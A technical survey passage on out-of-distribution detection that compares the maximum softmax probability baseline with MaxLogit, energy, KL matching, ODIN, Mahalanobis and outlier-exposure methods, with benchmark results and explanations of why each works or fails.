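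The last two columns of the table suggest a better answer. In all six tests with an AUROC of 90% or less, the average MSP was at least 5 percentage points higher for the anomalies than for the inputs the classifier got wrong. In the other ten tests, the average for the anomalies was lower or equal, except in one test where it was one point higher. Some link between these averages and the AUROC is inevitable, because both are calculated from the same probabilities. But the pattern shows that the MSP measures how strongly the classifier favors one known class over the others, not how unfamiliar the input is. The detector therefore accepts an unfamiliar input if it strongly activates one known class.

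This is not always a failure. Most words in a weblog are ordinary words with the same parts of speech as in a newspaper, so many of the tagger's confident answers may well be correct. The weblog test still counts accepting those words as a detector error. In the other weak cases, the classifier's answer is always wrong. A printed B may look like an 8, but it is not a digit, and every post from a left-out newsgroup gets a wrong topic.

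*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes the same weakness in terms of a network's internal features, the numbers that its last layer turns into logits. A small change in the features leaves the MSP almost unchanged if it is at right angles to the direction in which confidence rises fastest, so an input can have unusual features without an unusual MSP. The paper calls this a "structural blind spot", and it affects the detection of confident mistakes as well as unfamiliar inputs.

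An attacker can make matters worse by deliberately raising the confidence. Kalita and Singh altered images by at most 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel to make the classifier fail. The MSP's AUROC for distinguishing altered images from clean ones was 37%, worse than chance, because the altered images tended to get higher probabilities. The consistency score, which had done worse than the MSP on unaltered images, reached 83%. An attacker who knows about the consistency check can evade it too, but far fewer such attacks change the label.

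### A module that reconstructs the input

If the MSP depends on how uncertain the classifier is between classes, it should miss noise that the classifier handles well. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this with a second speech network. Noise had more than doubled the recurrent network's transcription errors. The second network was a plain three-layer one that looked at 11 short frames of sound and identified the phone in the middle frame. Noise barely raised its frame error rate, from 29.7% to 30.4%. The MSP's AUROC was only 68% for restaurant noise and 70% for car noise, compared with 98% for both on the recurrent network. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the poor detection to the small rise in errors, though the two networks differ in other ways.

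Their alternative, the abnormality module, uses information that the softmax discards. They trained it in two stages:

1. They attached a decoder to the classifier, a set of layers that tries to reconstruct the input from the classifier's internal representation. The classifier and decoder trained together on normal data.
2. They froze both and added new layers, which draw on the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction. These layers learned to distinguish normal training examples from deliberately distorted ones, and their output is a single number for how normal an input looks.

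The distorted speech examples contained white, pink or brown noise, which are artificial noises that differ in how their energy is spread across frequencies. The test used the same realistic noises as before, so the module had to generalise from one kind of distortion to another. The distorted MNIST examples were digits that Hendrycks and Gimpel had blurred, rotated or covered with Gaussian noise.

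| Test | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, abnormality module |
|---|---|---|
| Speech with restaurant noise | 68% | 95% |
| Speech with car noise | 70% | 98% |
| Chinese speech | 79% | 90% |
| Average of all nine speech tests | 80% | 97% |
| MNIST against notMNIST | 87% | 100% |
| Average of all five MNIST tests | 93% | 100% |

The module did better in all 14 tests, and the largest gains came where the MSP was weakest. However, the module trained on artificial examples of abnormal inputs, an advantage the baseline lacked. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not test how much of the gain came from the reconstruction and how much from those examples. They also report no results for the module on CIFAR or on text, so it is unknown whether it would have helped with the weblogs, the baseline's weakest case. Their introduction says that the module outperforms the baseline on "some (but not all) tasks", though it does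 no worse in any comparison they published.

According to Salehi and colleagues, reconstruction-based detectors assume that a network trained on normal data will reconstruct normal inputs well and anomalies badly, but later research found that neither is always true. Even a reconstruction that is perfect except for a one-pixel shift can produce a large error.

### Why the baseline became the standard comparison

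Unlike the MSP, which the classifier already computes, the abnormality module requires extra layers, extra training and a choice of distortions.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) compares how much computation and storage nine detectors need on ImageNet. The MSP added less than 0.0001% to the computation of one forward pass and stored nothing. ODIN added 300% because it needs a second forward pass and a backward pass. A nearest-neighbour detector, which compares each input with the stored features of the training images, added 64% and took up about 10.5 gigabytes.

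Hendrycks and Gimpel also made their comparison easy to repeat. They built their tests from existing public datasets, whereas earlier work on deep classifiers had often relied on poor or proprietary data, according to Salehi and colleagues. They asked later researchers to run the MSP on their own classifiers instead of copying the 2016 figures, so that the baseline could improve as networks did. This practice has lasted, and the sample code on the website of the OpenOOD benchmark suite, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), uses the MSP as its example.

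Another reason to keep the MSP is that it can both detect OOD inputs and distinguish a classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibration, cites later work in which many detectors that beat the MSP at the first task are worse than it at the second.

Salehi and colleagues call the MSP "nontrivial to surpass". Hendrycks co-wrote that survey, but benchmark results largely support the claim for anomalies close to the training data. *RankOOD* (2026) reprints OpenOOD's results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The MSP's AUROC is 88.0%, 80.3% and 83.3% on near-OOD images, and 90.7%, 77.8% and 90.1% on far-OOD images. Averaged over the three datasets, the MSP ranks fifth of 22 post-hoc detectors on near-OOD images, half a point behind the best, and twelfth on far-OOD images, 3.3 points behind the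 best.

The gap is wider on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that the MSP averages 81.6% there over near and far anomalies, while the best earlier detector in the same comparison averages 88.7%. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark drawn from ImageNet's own validation set, is harder still, with the MSP's AUROC between 71.7% and 75.7% across eight classifiers.

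## Scoring inputs by logits and features when there are many classes

Many of the thousand classes in ImageNet-1K look alike, which is one reason the MSP does worse there. If a photograph of a dog could show either of two breeds, the classifier gives each about half the probability, so the MSP is low and the detector may flag an ordinary dog. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out this fault in 2019 and proposed using the largest logit instead. Their detector, MaxLogit, has the anomaly score −maxₖ zₖ, where zₖ is the logit of class k.

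Ten classes are enough to show the difference:

| Image | Logits | MSP | Largest logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog that fits two breeds equally | 12, 12 and eight zeros | 0.50 | 12 | 12.7 |
| Strange image | 4 and nine zeros | 0.86 | 4 | 4.2 |

The strange image has a higher MSP than the dog image, so an MSP threshold that flags only one of them will flag the dog. Thresholding the largest logit instead flags the strange image.

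The last column is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, put a minus sign in front of it and call the result the energy:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The strange image has the higher energy (−4.2, compared with −12.7 for the dog) and therefore the higher anomaly score. A simple equation connects the three scores:

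log MSP = largest logit − log-sum-exp

For the dog this is 12 − 12.7 = −0.7, the logarithm of 0.5. The subtraction cancels the overall level of the logits, so the MSP reflects only the differences between them. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar image had an MSP of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 network and a house number had 0.99, but their log-sum-exps were 11.2 and 7.1. The log-sum-exp exceeds the largest logit by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand, so energy and MaxLogit often rank inputs similarly.

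Adding 5 to every logit of an image changes neither its probabilities nor the training loss, so it is not obvious why the height of the logits should indicate familiarity. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training inputs, and that energy is aligned with how probable an input is. The loss alone cannot guarantee this, because it does not depend on the overall height of the logits. Small initial weights and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, probably explain why the height is still informative. They keep the weights that connect each feature to the classes summing to roughly zero, so the logits of an image also average about zero. A logit far above the average must then be large itself.

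### MaxLogit on ImageNet, Places365 and unfamiliar species

Hendrycks and colleagues compared the two scores on networks trained on ImageNet-1K and on Places365. The anomalies included computer-generated blobs and Rademacher noise, in which every pixel value is at one extreme or the other. LSUN is a set of scene photographs, and Places69 contains scenes from classes that Places365 lacks. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

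| Anomalies | ImageNet, MSP | ImageNet, MaxLogit | Places365, MSP | Places365, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| Rademacher noise | 89 | 98 | 89 | 93 |
| Blobs | 80 | 79 | 72 | 98 |
| Textures | 80 | 87 | 65 | 79 |
| LSUN | 75 | 77 | – | – |
| Places365 | 79 | 83 | – | – |
| Places69 | – | – | 61 | 64 |
| Mean as published | 85.2 | 87.2 | 76.0 | 85.8 |

The published mean for the MSP on ImageNet appears to be wrong, since the six rows average 83.8%. With that average, MaxLogit's gain would be about 3.5 points instead of 2. The main results table of the 2019 version is also unreliable for ImageNet, because it omits the blobs and prints some of the blob figures under Rademacher noise. The figures above come from the full table in the appendix.

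On Places365 the gain is nearly 10 points, but it falls to 6 without the blobs. Places69 is the most realistic of these tests, since a deployed scene classifier is more likely to meet a new kind of scene than a screen of blobs. On Places69 the AUROC rises only from 61% to 64%, and the FPR95 gets slightly worse, from 88% to 89%.

On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap little, MaxLogit barely improves on the MSP, with an average AUROC of 90.22% compared with 90.08%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this small gain is why nobody had appreciated the largest logit before. But similar AUROCs can hide a difference at strict thresholds. On another CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues found that energy raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and lowered it for textures and house numbers. Yet at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, energy reduced the share of anomalies accepted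 from 51% to 33%.

The 2022 version of the MaxLogit paper adds a harder test called Species. It contains more than 700,000 images from the iNaturalist website, covering over a thousand species that are not classes in ImageNet-21K, the larger version of ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues built it because networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K have already seen many of the things that are supposed to be anomalies. For example, more than 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes overlap with those of CIFAR-10.

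Three networks of different designs gave similar results. The average AUROC over ten groups of species was 54% to 55% for the MSP and 62% to 63% for MaxLogit. With the ResNet, a standard convolutional design, the MSP was worse than chance for six groups. Its AUROC for amphibians was 40%, so an unfamiliar amphibian usually got a more confident prediction than an image from a known class. MaxLogit raised this to 48%. The paper describes MaxLogit as better on every group, but it was slightly worse than the MSP for mammals with two of the three networks.

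### Images with several correct labels

A street photograph may show a person, a bicycle and a dog, and all three labels are correct. A multi-label classifier therefore applies the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), to each logit z separately, and the resulting probabilities need not add up to 1. Applying a softmax to these logits recreates the problem of the two dog breeds, because the more known objects an image contains, the less probability is left for each.

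Hendrycks and colleagues trained multi-label networks on two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO. The anomalies were images from 20 other classes, such as dolphin, octopus, croissant and bamboo. MaxLogit's AUROC was 90.9% on PASCAL VOC and 90.3% on MS-COCO, compared with 74.2% and 70.7% for the MSP. Its FPR95 on PASCAL VOC was 35.6%, compared with 82.3% for the MSP. Averaging the logits did slightly worse than chance on PASCAL VOC (47.9%) and slightly better on MS-COCO (55.5%). The isolation forest, a classic anomaly detector that scores a point by how few random cuts isolate it, did worse than chance on both, at 46.3% and 41.4%.

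The MSP is a weak baseline here because the networks were not trained with a softmax. The sigmoid always rises with the logit, so the largest sigmoid probability ranks images in the same order as the largest logit. MaxLogit therefore ranks images by the multi-label network's ordinary confidence, and its advantage over the MSP comes from not normalizing scores across labels. Basart (2021) says in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, that almost all earlier robustness techniques failed to carry over to multi-label data.

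### KL matching

An ambiguous dog is normal because dogs often produce split predictions. Hendrycks and colleagues turned this observation into a second detector, KL matching:

1. Run the classifier on held-out normal images and group them by predicted class. The images need no labels.
2. Average the softmax outputs in each group to get a template dₖ for class k.
3. Compare the softmax output p of a new image with every template. The anomaly score is the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / dₖᵢ), where i runs over the classes.

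Suppose the template for one breed gives that breed 60% and the similar breed 40%. The dog's output of 50% each has a divergence of only 0.02 from this template. The strange image has 86% on one class, say "truck", and the rest spread evenly. If normal trucks average 99% on that class, the strange image's divergence from the truck template is 0.25. KL matching therefore ranks the two images correctly, although it uses the same softmax probabilities as the MSP.

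This suggests that much of the problem comes from keeping only the maximum. KL matching averaged 88.7% on ImageNet, above MaxLogit's 87.2%, and tied with it on Places365 at 85.8%. On ImageNet, KL matching detected the blobs with an AUROC of 99%, compared with 79% for MaxLogit. Hendrycks and colleagues still recommended MaxLogit because it performs about as well and needs no extra data. Basart reports that the "Typicality Score", which seems to be the same idea as KL matching, beat the baseline on everything except segmentation, where each pixel gets its own prediction.

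### How the rival scores work and what they require

For ODIN, Liang and colleagues considered temperatures T of up to 1,000, the value used in their main CIFAR-10 example. At such a high temperature the exponentials are almost linear, and with K classes the largest probability is approximately

(1/K) · (1 + (largest logit − average logit) / T)

ODIN then ranks images by how much the largest logit exceeds the average logit. For the dog this gap is 12 − 2.4 = 9.6, and for the strange image it is 4 − 0.4 = 3.6, so the temperature already corrects the MSP's mistake. When the logits average zero, the ranking is nearly the same as MaxLogit's.

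ODIN's other step changes each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the largest probability:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

S is the largest softmax probability after dividing the logits by T, and ∇ₓ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. Liang and colleagues expected the change to raise the score of normal images more than that of anomalies. Hendrycks and colleagues combined ODIN with MaxLogit on their large datasets. The AUROC was 88.8% on ImageNet and 86.5% on Places365, only 1.6 and 0.7 points above MaxLogit alone.

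Other detectors ignore the logits and measure distances between the network's internal features. The Mahalanobis detector computes the mean feature vector μₖ of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how the features vary together. For an image with features h, the anomaly score is

minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

This is a squared distance to the nearest class mean in which a deviation counts for more if the feature varies little. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score when the feature's variance is 4, but 16 when it is 0.25. When a variance is almost zero, inverting the covariance matrix becomes unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues consistently hit such numerical errors with 1,000 classes and could not report a result. *GHOST*, a later method for open-set recognition, gives each class its own Gaussian but assumes the features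 are uncorrelated, so there is no full covariance matrix to invert.

The nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of a class. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes its score as the distance from the image's features to the k-th nearest of the stored training features. A large distance suggests an anomaly. If k is above 1, one odd training image cannot make an anomaly look normal.

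DICE, by Sun and Li, prunes the weights of the last layer. A class's logit is a weighted sum of the features, so each feature contributes its activation times its weight. DICE averages these contributions over normal data, keeps the 10% of weights with the highest average contributions and sets the rest to zero. It then computes the energy from the resulting logits. This is meant to stop an anomaly from raising a logit through many small, irrelevant contributions.

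| Detector | What it needs besides the trained classifier |
|---|---|
| MSP, MaxLogit, energy | Nothing |
| KL matching | Unlabelled normal images |
| ODIN | A gradient for every input, and a temperature and pixel change to tune |
| Mahalanobis | Training features with class labels, and a stable inverse of their covariance matrix |
| Nearest neighbour | Stored training features, a search through them for every input, and a choice of k |
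| DICE | Average contributions on normal data, and the share of weights to keep |

### The familiarity hypothesis

Thomas Dietterich, a co-author of the outlier exposure paper, and Alexander Guyer proposed that the largest logit works because it detects the absence of familiar features, an explanation they called the familiarity hypothesis. A network trained on known classes learns features such as fur or wheels, and each class's logit rises when its features are active. A new object activates fewer of these features, so every logit stays low. On this view, the network does not represent what is new about the object.

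Some of the evidence comes from a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. In images of these classes, about 10 features on average had an activation above 1, compared with 6 in images of the other four classes. But the additional activity in images of the training classes could have come from the background instead of the object.

To check this, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight PASCAL VOC classes, supplemented with matching ImageNet photographs, and used seven other classes as anomalies. They blurred the object in each known image but left the background sharp. A feature whose activation changed must depend at least partly on the object. They then took the anomaly with the lowest maximum logit and calculated which features made that logit lower than the average for known images. Features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for 6.2 units of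 the 7.5-unit gap. Across all 857 anomalies, the same type of feature explained nearly all the variation in the score.

The hypothesis also led to three predictions:

- **MaxLogit should beat Mahalanobis distance**, which gives weight to features that are irrelevant to the class. In five tests on held-out classes, MaxLogit's AUROC was between 73% and 88%, and that of the Mahalanobis detector between 45% and 63%.
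- **Hiding a familiar object should cause false alarms.** Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 67% to 54%.
- **Training on extra labelled classes should help**, because the features become more specific. With 10 known CIFAR-100 classes, adding 80 others to the training raised the AUROC from 76% to 89% on 10 classes that were still new.

All three predictions came true, but they don't support the hypothesis equally well. The Mahalanobis detector may have failed for a different reason, such as a poor estimate of the covariance. Training on extra classes could also help by teaching the network features that new objects activate, which would count against the hypothesis. Dietterich and Guyer checked this and found that images of new classes still activated fewer features than familiar ones after the extra training. The blurring experiments are the most direct evidence, but they concern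 one classifier whose AUROC was only 67% to begin with.

If the hypothesis is right, a new class that shares most of its features with a known one will be especially hard to detect. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a network tends to confidently mistake new categories for similar known ones. The small gain on Places69 fits this pattern, since an unfamiliar kind of room still has walls, windows and furniture.

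An attacker could exploit the same weakness by adding familiar features to the background of an image, which would raise a logit and hide the new object. The same thing can happen in an ordinary photograph if a dog stands next to an unknown machine. The dog's features keep the largest logit high, and the detector misses the machine. Dietterich and Guyer did not test this case, but they suggest locating the objects in an image first and then scoring each one separately.

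## Training a classifier with auxiliary outliers

Ordinary training doesn't teach a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar images, so post-hoc detectors rely on whatever difference happens to appear between its outputs for familiar and unfamiliar ones. Outlier exposure (OE) trains the classifier to produce that difference. In their 2018 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier to label the usual images correctly and to spread its probability evenly over all the classes when shown images from a large, unrelated collection, the auxiliary outliers. They expected it to become unsure about new kinds of anomaly as well.

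### The penalty for confident outputs

The training loss has two parts:

loss = average of −log p_y(x) over the training data + λ · average of H(U; p(x′)) over the outliers

The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy, which is small when the correct class y gets a high probability. The second is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution U to the classifier's output on an outlier x′. With K classes it is

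H(U; p) = −(1/K) · Σₖ log pₖ

Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. The penalty is (0.094 + 9 × 4.605) / 10 = 4.15, nearly all of it from the nine small probabilities. A uniform output, with 0.1 for every class, has a penalty of 2.30, the lowest possible.

The derivative of the penalty with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − 1/K. In the example it is 0.81 for the favoured class and −0.09 for each of the others, so training lowers the high logit and raises the other nine until all ten are equal. Later losses use other targets, partly because uniform labels suppress the differences between predictions too strongly, as *AOE* (2026) argues.

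The recipe has three steps:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way, or take one that someone has already trained.
2. Fine-tune a copy of it with the combined loss. Most image classifiers got ten epochs (passes over the training set) with λ = 0.5, and text classifiers got two epochs with λ = 1.0.
3. Use the negative of the MSP as the anomaly score, as before.

The outliers for the CIFAR and SVHN classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Classifiers for Tiny ImageNet and Places365 used the ImageNet collection with about 22,000 classes, and text classifiers used sentences from Wikipedia. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image that also appeared in the CIFAR datasets or in ImageNet-1K, to keep test anomalies out of training. They chose λ using artificial anomalies, such as noise, the average of two training images, or a training image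 cut into 16 squares and shuffled. They then tested each fine-tuned classifier on all its test anomalies with the same settings.

Fine-tuning barely changed the CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate, which went from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training from scratch with the combined loss lowered the error rate to 4.26% and gave an FPR95 of 6.15%, compared with 9.50% after fine-tuning. Hendrycks and colleagues still fine-tuned in most experiments because training from scratch takes more time and sometimes more memory.

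Those error rates are for ordinary test images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared two CIFAR-10 classifiers on covariate-shifted images, and the one trained with OE was more than 10% less accurate. A classifier trained to give low-confidence predictions on unusual images may also do worse on unusual images of the classes it was trained on.

### Earlier versions of the penalty

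In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) had already used the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the output as a penalty. This divergence equals H(U; p) minus the constant log K, so it has the same effect on training.

Their results with real outliers were mixed. They trained a house-number classifier with CIFAR-10 images as outliers and set the threshold to accept 95% of normal images. Training with these outliers raised the share of Tiny ImageNet images it detected from 49% to 100%, although the training data included no Tiny ImageNet images. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as outliers detected 99.8% of house numbers, but the share of Tiny ImageNet images it detected fell from 13.6% to 9.9%. This classifier had apparently learned what house numbers look like but little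 about anomalies in general.

A toy experiment by Lee and colleagues suggested a remedy. They trained a small network on two clusters of points in a plane and 100 outliers. When the outliers were scattered over a square 100 units wide, the network stayed confident in empty areas near the clusters. When the outliers came from a square 40 units wide, the network was confident nowhere in the larger square except at the clusters. They concluded that outliers close to the training data are the most useful, and that covering the whole space of possible images would take far too many outliers.

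They therefore generated outliers with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. They also penalized the generator when the classifier was confident about the generated images. Together, the discriminator and the penalty should lead the generator to produce images that resemble the training data but belong to no class.

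OE replaced the generator with a large and varied collection of real images. It also changed the test. Lee and colleagues had tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each set of test anomalies, while Hendrycks and colleagues ran the GAN method with its default settings and used a single model for all the anomalies. They then fine-tuned the GAN-trained network with OE:

| Training data | Measure | MSP | With GAN | With GAN and OE |
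|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

The comparison puts the GAN at somewhat of a disadvantage, since it might have done better with settings tuned on separate validation anomalies. But the gap is large, and downloading a dataset is much easier than training a GAN. Hendrycks and colleagues did not try the GAN on larger images or text because it could not generate them reliably.

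In the same year, the open-set researchers Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) arrived at the same penalty in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* and applied it to real examples of classes outside the task. In one experiment, they trained a digit classifier with handwritten Latin letters as outliers and tested it on Devanagari characters. They also proved that, if the last layer has no bias terms, the penalty is lowest when every feature is zero. This fits the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that a new object activates few features, and suggests that training with outliers strengthens an existing signal. Their second loss shrinks the features of outliers directly and requires those of known classes to stay above a minimum size. Compared with this work, OE mainly adds larger and more varied sets of outliers and broader tests.

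### Results on images and text

The table gives averages over eight to ten sets of anomalies. The false alarm rates use the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies for images and 90% for text. TREC is a set of questions sorted into 50 types, and SST contains positive and negative film reviews.

| Training data | False alarms, MSP | False alarms, with OE | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
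| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

OE improved every average, usually by far more than the changes of score in the previous section did. The averages for images include artificial anomalies, which are easier to detect after OE. For the two CIFAR classifiers, three of the eight sets consist of noise or computer-generated blobs. Without those three sets, OE lowers the average FPR95 from 40.3% to 14.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.0% to 53.3% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 detector would still flag more than half of all normal images when set to catch 95% of the anomalous photographs.

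Training with auxiliary outliers can help a classifier detect anomalies that don't resemble them. When the house-number classifier was trained with ordinary web pictures as outliers, its FPR95 fell from 11.4% to 0.3% for icons and emojis, and from 6.4% to 0.1% for photographed letters. House numbers look so much alike that a classifier can probably learn to recognise them as a group and treat everything else as anomalous.

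After OE, a score that uses all the class probabilities works better than the MSP. Such a score had only matched the MSP in 2016, but OE trains the whole output to be uniform on outliers, so the small probabilities also help detect them. Replacing the MSP with −H(U; p) lowered the FPR95 from 38.5% to 33.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 28.2% to 19.6% on Places365. For the Tiny ImageNet classifier, it raised the AUROC on Gaussian noise from 76.5% to 97.1%.

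OE also works with detectors other than the MSP. Terrance DeVries and Graham Taylor had added a branch to the classifier that outputs a separate confidence estimate between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, this branch had an FPR95 of 38.7%, compared with 49.3% for the MSP of the same network. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained the branch to give outliers low confidence, its FPR95 fell to 20.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, the branch alone was slightly worse than the MSP (66.9% compared with 64.3%), but OE lowered its FPR95 to 20.1%.

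### Where outlier exposure barely helps

OE made almost no difference in two tests in the appendix of the 2018 paper. These appear first below, followed by three others for comparison.

| Training data | Anomalies | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| Places365 | Places69 (new kinds of scene) | 61.5% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% |
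| Places365 | ImageNet-1K | 63.0% | 86.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 800 other ImageNet classes | 72.8% | 97.9% |

Other measures confirm this. The AUPR fell from 34.3% to 32.6% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and the FPR95 rose from 87.3% to 87.5% for Places69.

A result by Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, helps to explain the pattern. They worked out which outputs minimise the OE loss when data are unlimited. Let q(y) be the best possible probability of class y for an ordinary classifier, and s the probability that the input came from the training data and not from the auxiliary outliers. The ideal output is

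p(y) = s · q(y) + (1 − s) / K

Suppose q gives one of ten classes a probability of 0.95. If s is 0.1, the MSP is 0.185, and the detector will flag the input. If s is 0.9, the MSP is 0.865, and the detector will probably accept it. OE therefore teaches the classifier to distinguish its training data from one collection of outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained a network to make this distinction explicitly while classifying inputs, and it detected anomalies about as well as OE.

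In both failures, the anomalies look more like the training data than like the outliers. The Places365 classifier learns to separate scenes from the mostly object-centred photographs in ImageNet. An unfamiliar kind of room is still a scene, so s stays high. A CIFAR-10 truck resembles the pickup trucks and buses in CIFAR-100 more than a typical web image. The reverse test is easier because CIFAR-100 includes flowers, furniture and people, which don't resemble anything in CIFAR-10.

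OE can detect anomalies close to the training data. The Tiny ImageNet classifier detects other ImageNet classes very well, probably because its auxiliary outliers cover thousands of similar classes. But OE helps no more than MaxLogit did on a new kind of scene.

### Density models that rate house numbers as likely

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that flagging inputs to which a density model gives low likelihood can fail badly as a way to find anomalies. The method seems more direct than using a classifier, because a density model learns the distribution of the inputs, while a classifier learns only to tell classes apart. They trained Glow, a model that turns images into simple random numbers through reversible steps, on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, and images of house numbers,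 which were not in the training data, averaged 2.39, where lower means more likely.

An image of this size has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so a difference of 1.07 bits per dimension makes a typical house number's density about 2 to the power of 3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. The same reversal occurred with two other kinds of density model, and when a model trained on pictures of clothing received handwritten digits. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models did not remove the reversal. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

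Nalisnick and colleagues explain that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation. A simple case shows why less variation raises the density. If 3,072 independent numbers are drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest where all of them are zero, but nearly every sample lies about 55 units from that point. A plain, low-contrast image similarly has a high density but is unlikely to be sampled. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits, and reducing an image's contrast raised its likelihood. The mathematical version of this explanation relies on a rough approximation and covers only a restricted form of Glow.

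It remains puzzling that a model that assigns such high likelihood to images of house numbers never generates any. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, point out that probability is density times volume. Simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so they can occupy a region so thin that even an enormous density gives it almost no probability. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an image only if its likelihood is high and the region around it extends in many directions. To explain the high density itself, they cite earlier findings that models like Glow mainly learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which unrelated images can share. Researchers have not settled the matter. *Resultant* (2024) calls the fundamental reasons "challenging and unresolved", and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based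 OOD Detection* (2026) returns to the problem.

Bitterwolf and colleagues offer an explanation based on a proof that ranking inputs by their true density gives the same order as an ideal classifier trained to separate the training data from uniform noise. Learning to recognise noise helps little in distinguishing the training data from other natural images. In that sense, a density model resembles a detector whose only auxiliary outliers are noise, while OE supplies more realistic ones.

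Hendrycks and colleagues applied OE to PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. They fine-tuned it for two epochs on pairs of one training image and one outlier, with the loss

max{0, number of pixels + nll(x_in) − nll(x_out)}

Here nll is the negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less likely images. Suppose a training image of 1,024 pixels has an nll of 6,000 and the outlier has an nll of 5,000. The loss is 1,024 + 6,000 − 5,000 = 2,024. The loss is zero when the outlier's nll exceeds the training image's by at least 1,024, and the pair then has no effect on training.

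The AUROC for house numbers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%, and the average over eight sets of anomalies rose from 65.8% to 83.7%. This only partly fixes the problem, since the model still flags 86.9% of normal images at the threshold that catches 95% of house numbers. Reversing the original scores would have given an AUROC of 84.2% on house numbers, but it would have ruined noise detection. The CIFAR-10 classifier with OE reaches 98.4% on the same images, so it is the better detector where labels are available.

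OE also improved anomaly detection with language models, which are density models for text. Hendrycks and colleagues trained small language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, then fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text to assign equal probability to every possible next token. The anomalies were emails, reviews, weblogs and other web text. The average AUROC rose from 81.2% to 99.2% for a model that predicts whole words, and from 77.5% to 86.3% for one that predicts single characters. However, at the threshold that catches 90% of anomalies, the character model still flagged 89.4% of normal sequences.

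### Calibration when half the inputs are anomalous

Calibration usually concerns only normal inputs, but a deployed classifier also assigns confidence to anomalies, and every label it gives them is wrong. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on normal images, and 100 of them get 80% confidence. If 100 anomalies get the same confidence, only 80 of the 200 predictions are correct, so the accuracy is 40%.

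Hendrycks and colleagues first calibrated each classifier with a standard method, adjusting its softmax temperature on held-out normal images. They then measured calibration on equal numbers of normal and anomalous images. They sorted the predictions by confidence, divided them into groups of about 100, and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the average squared difference between the two.

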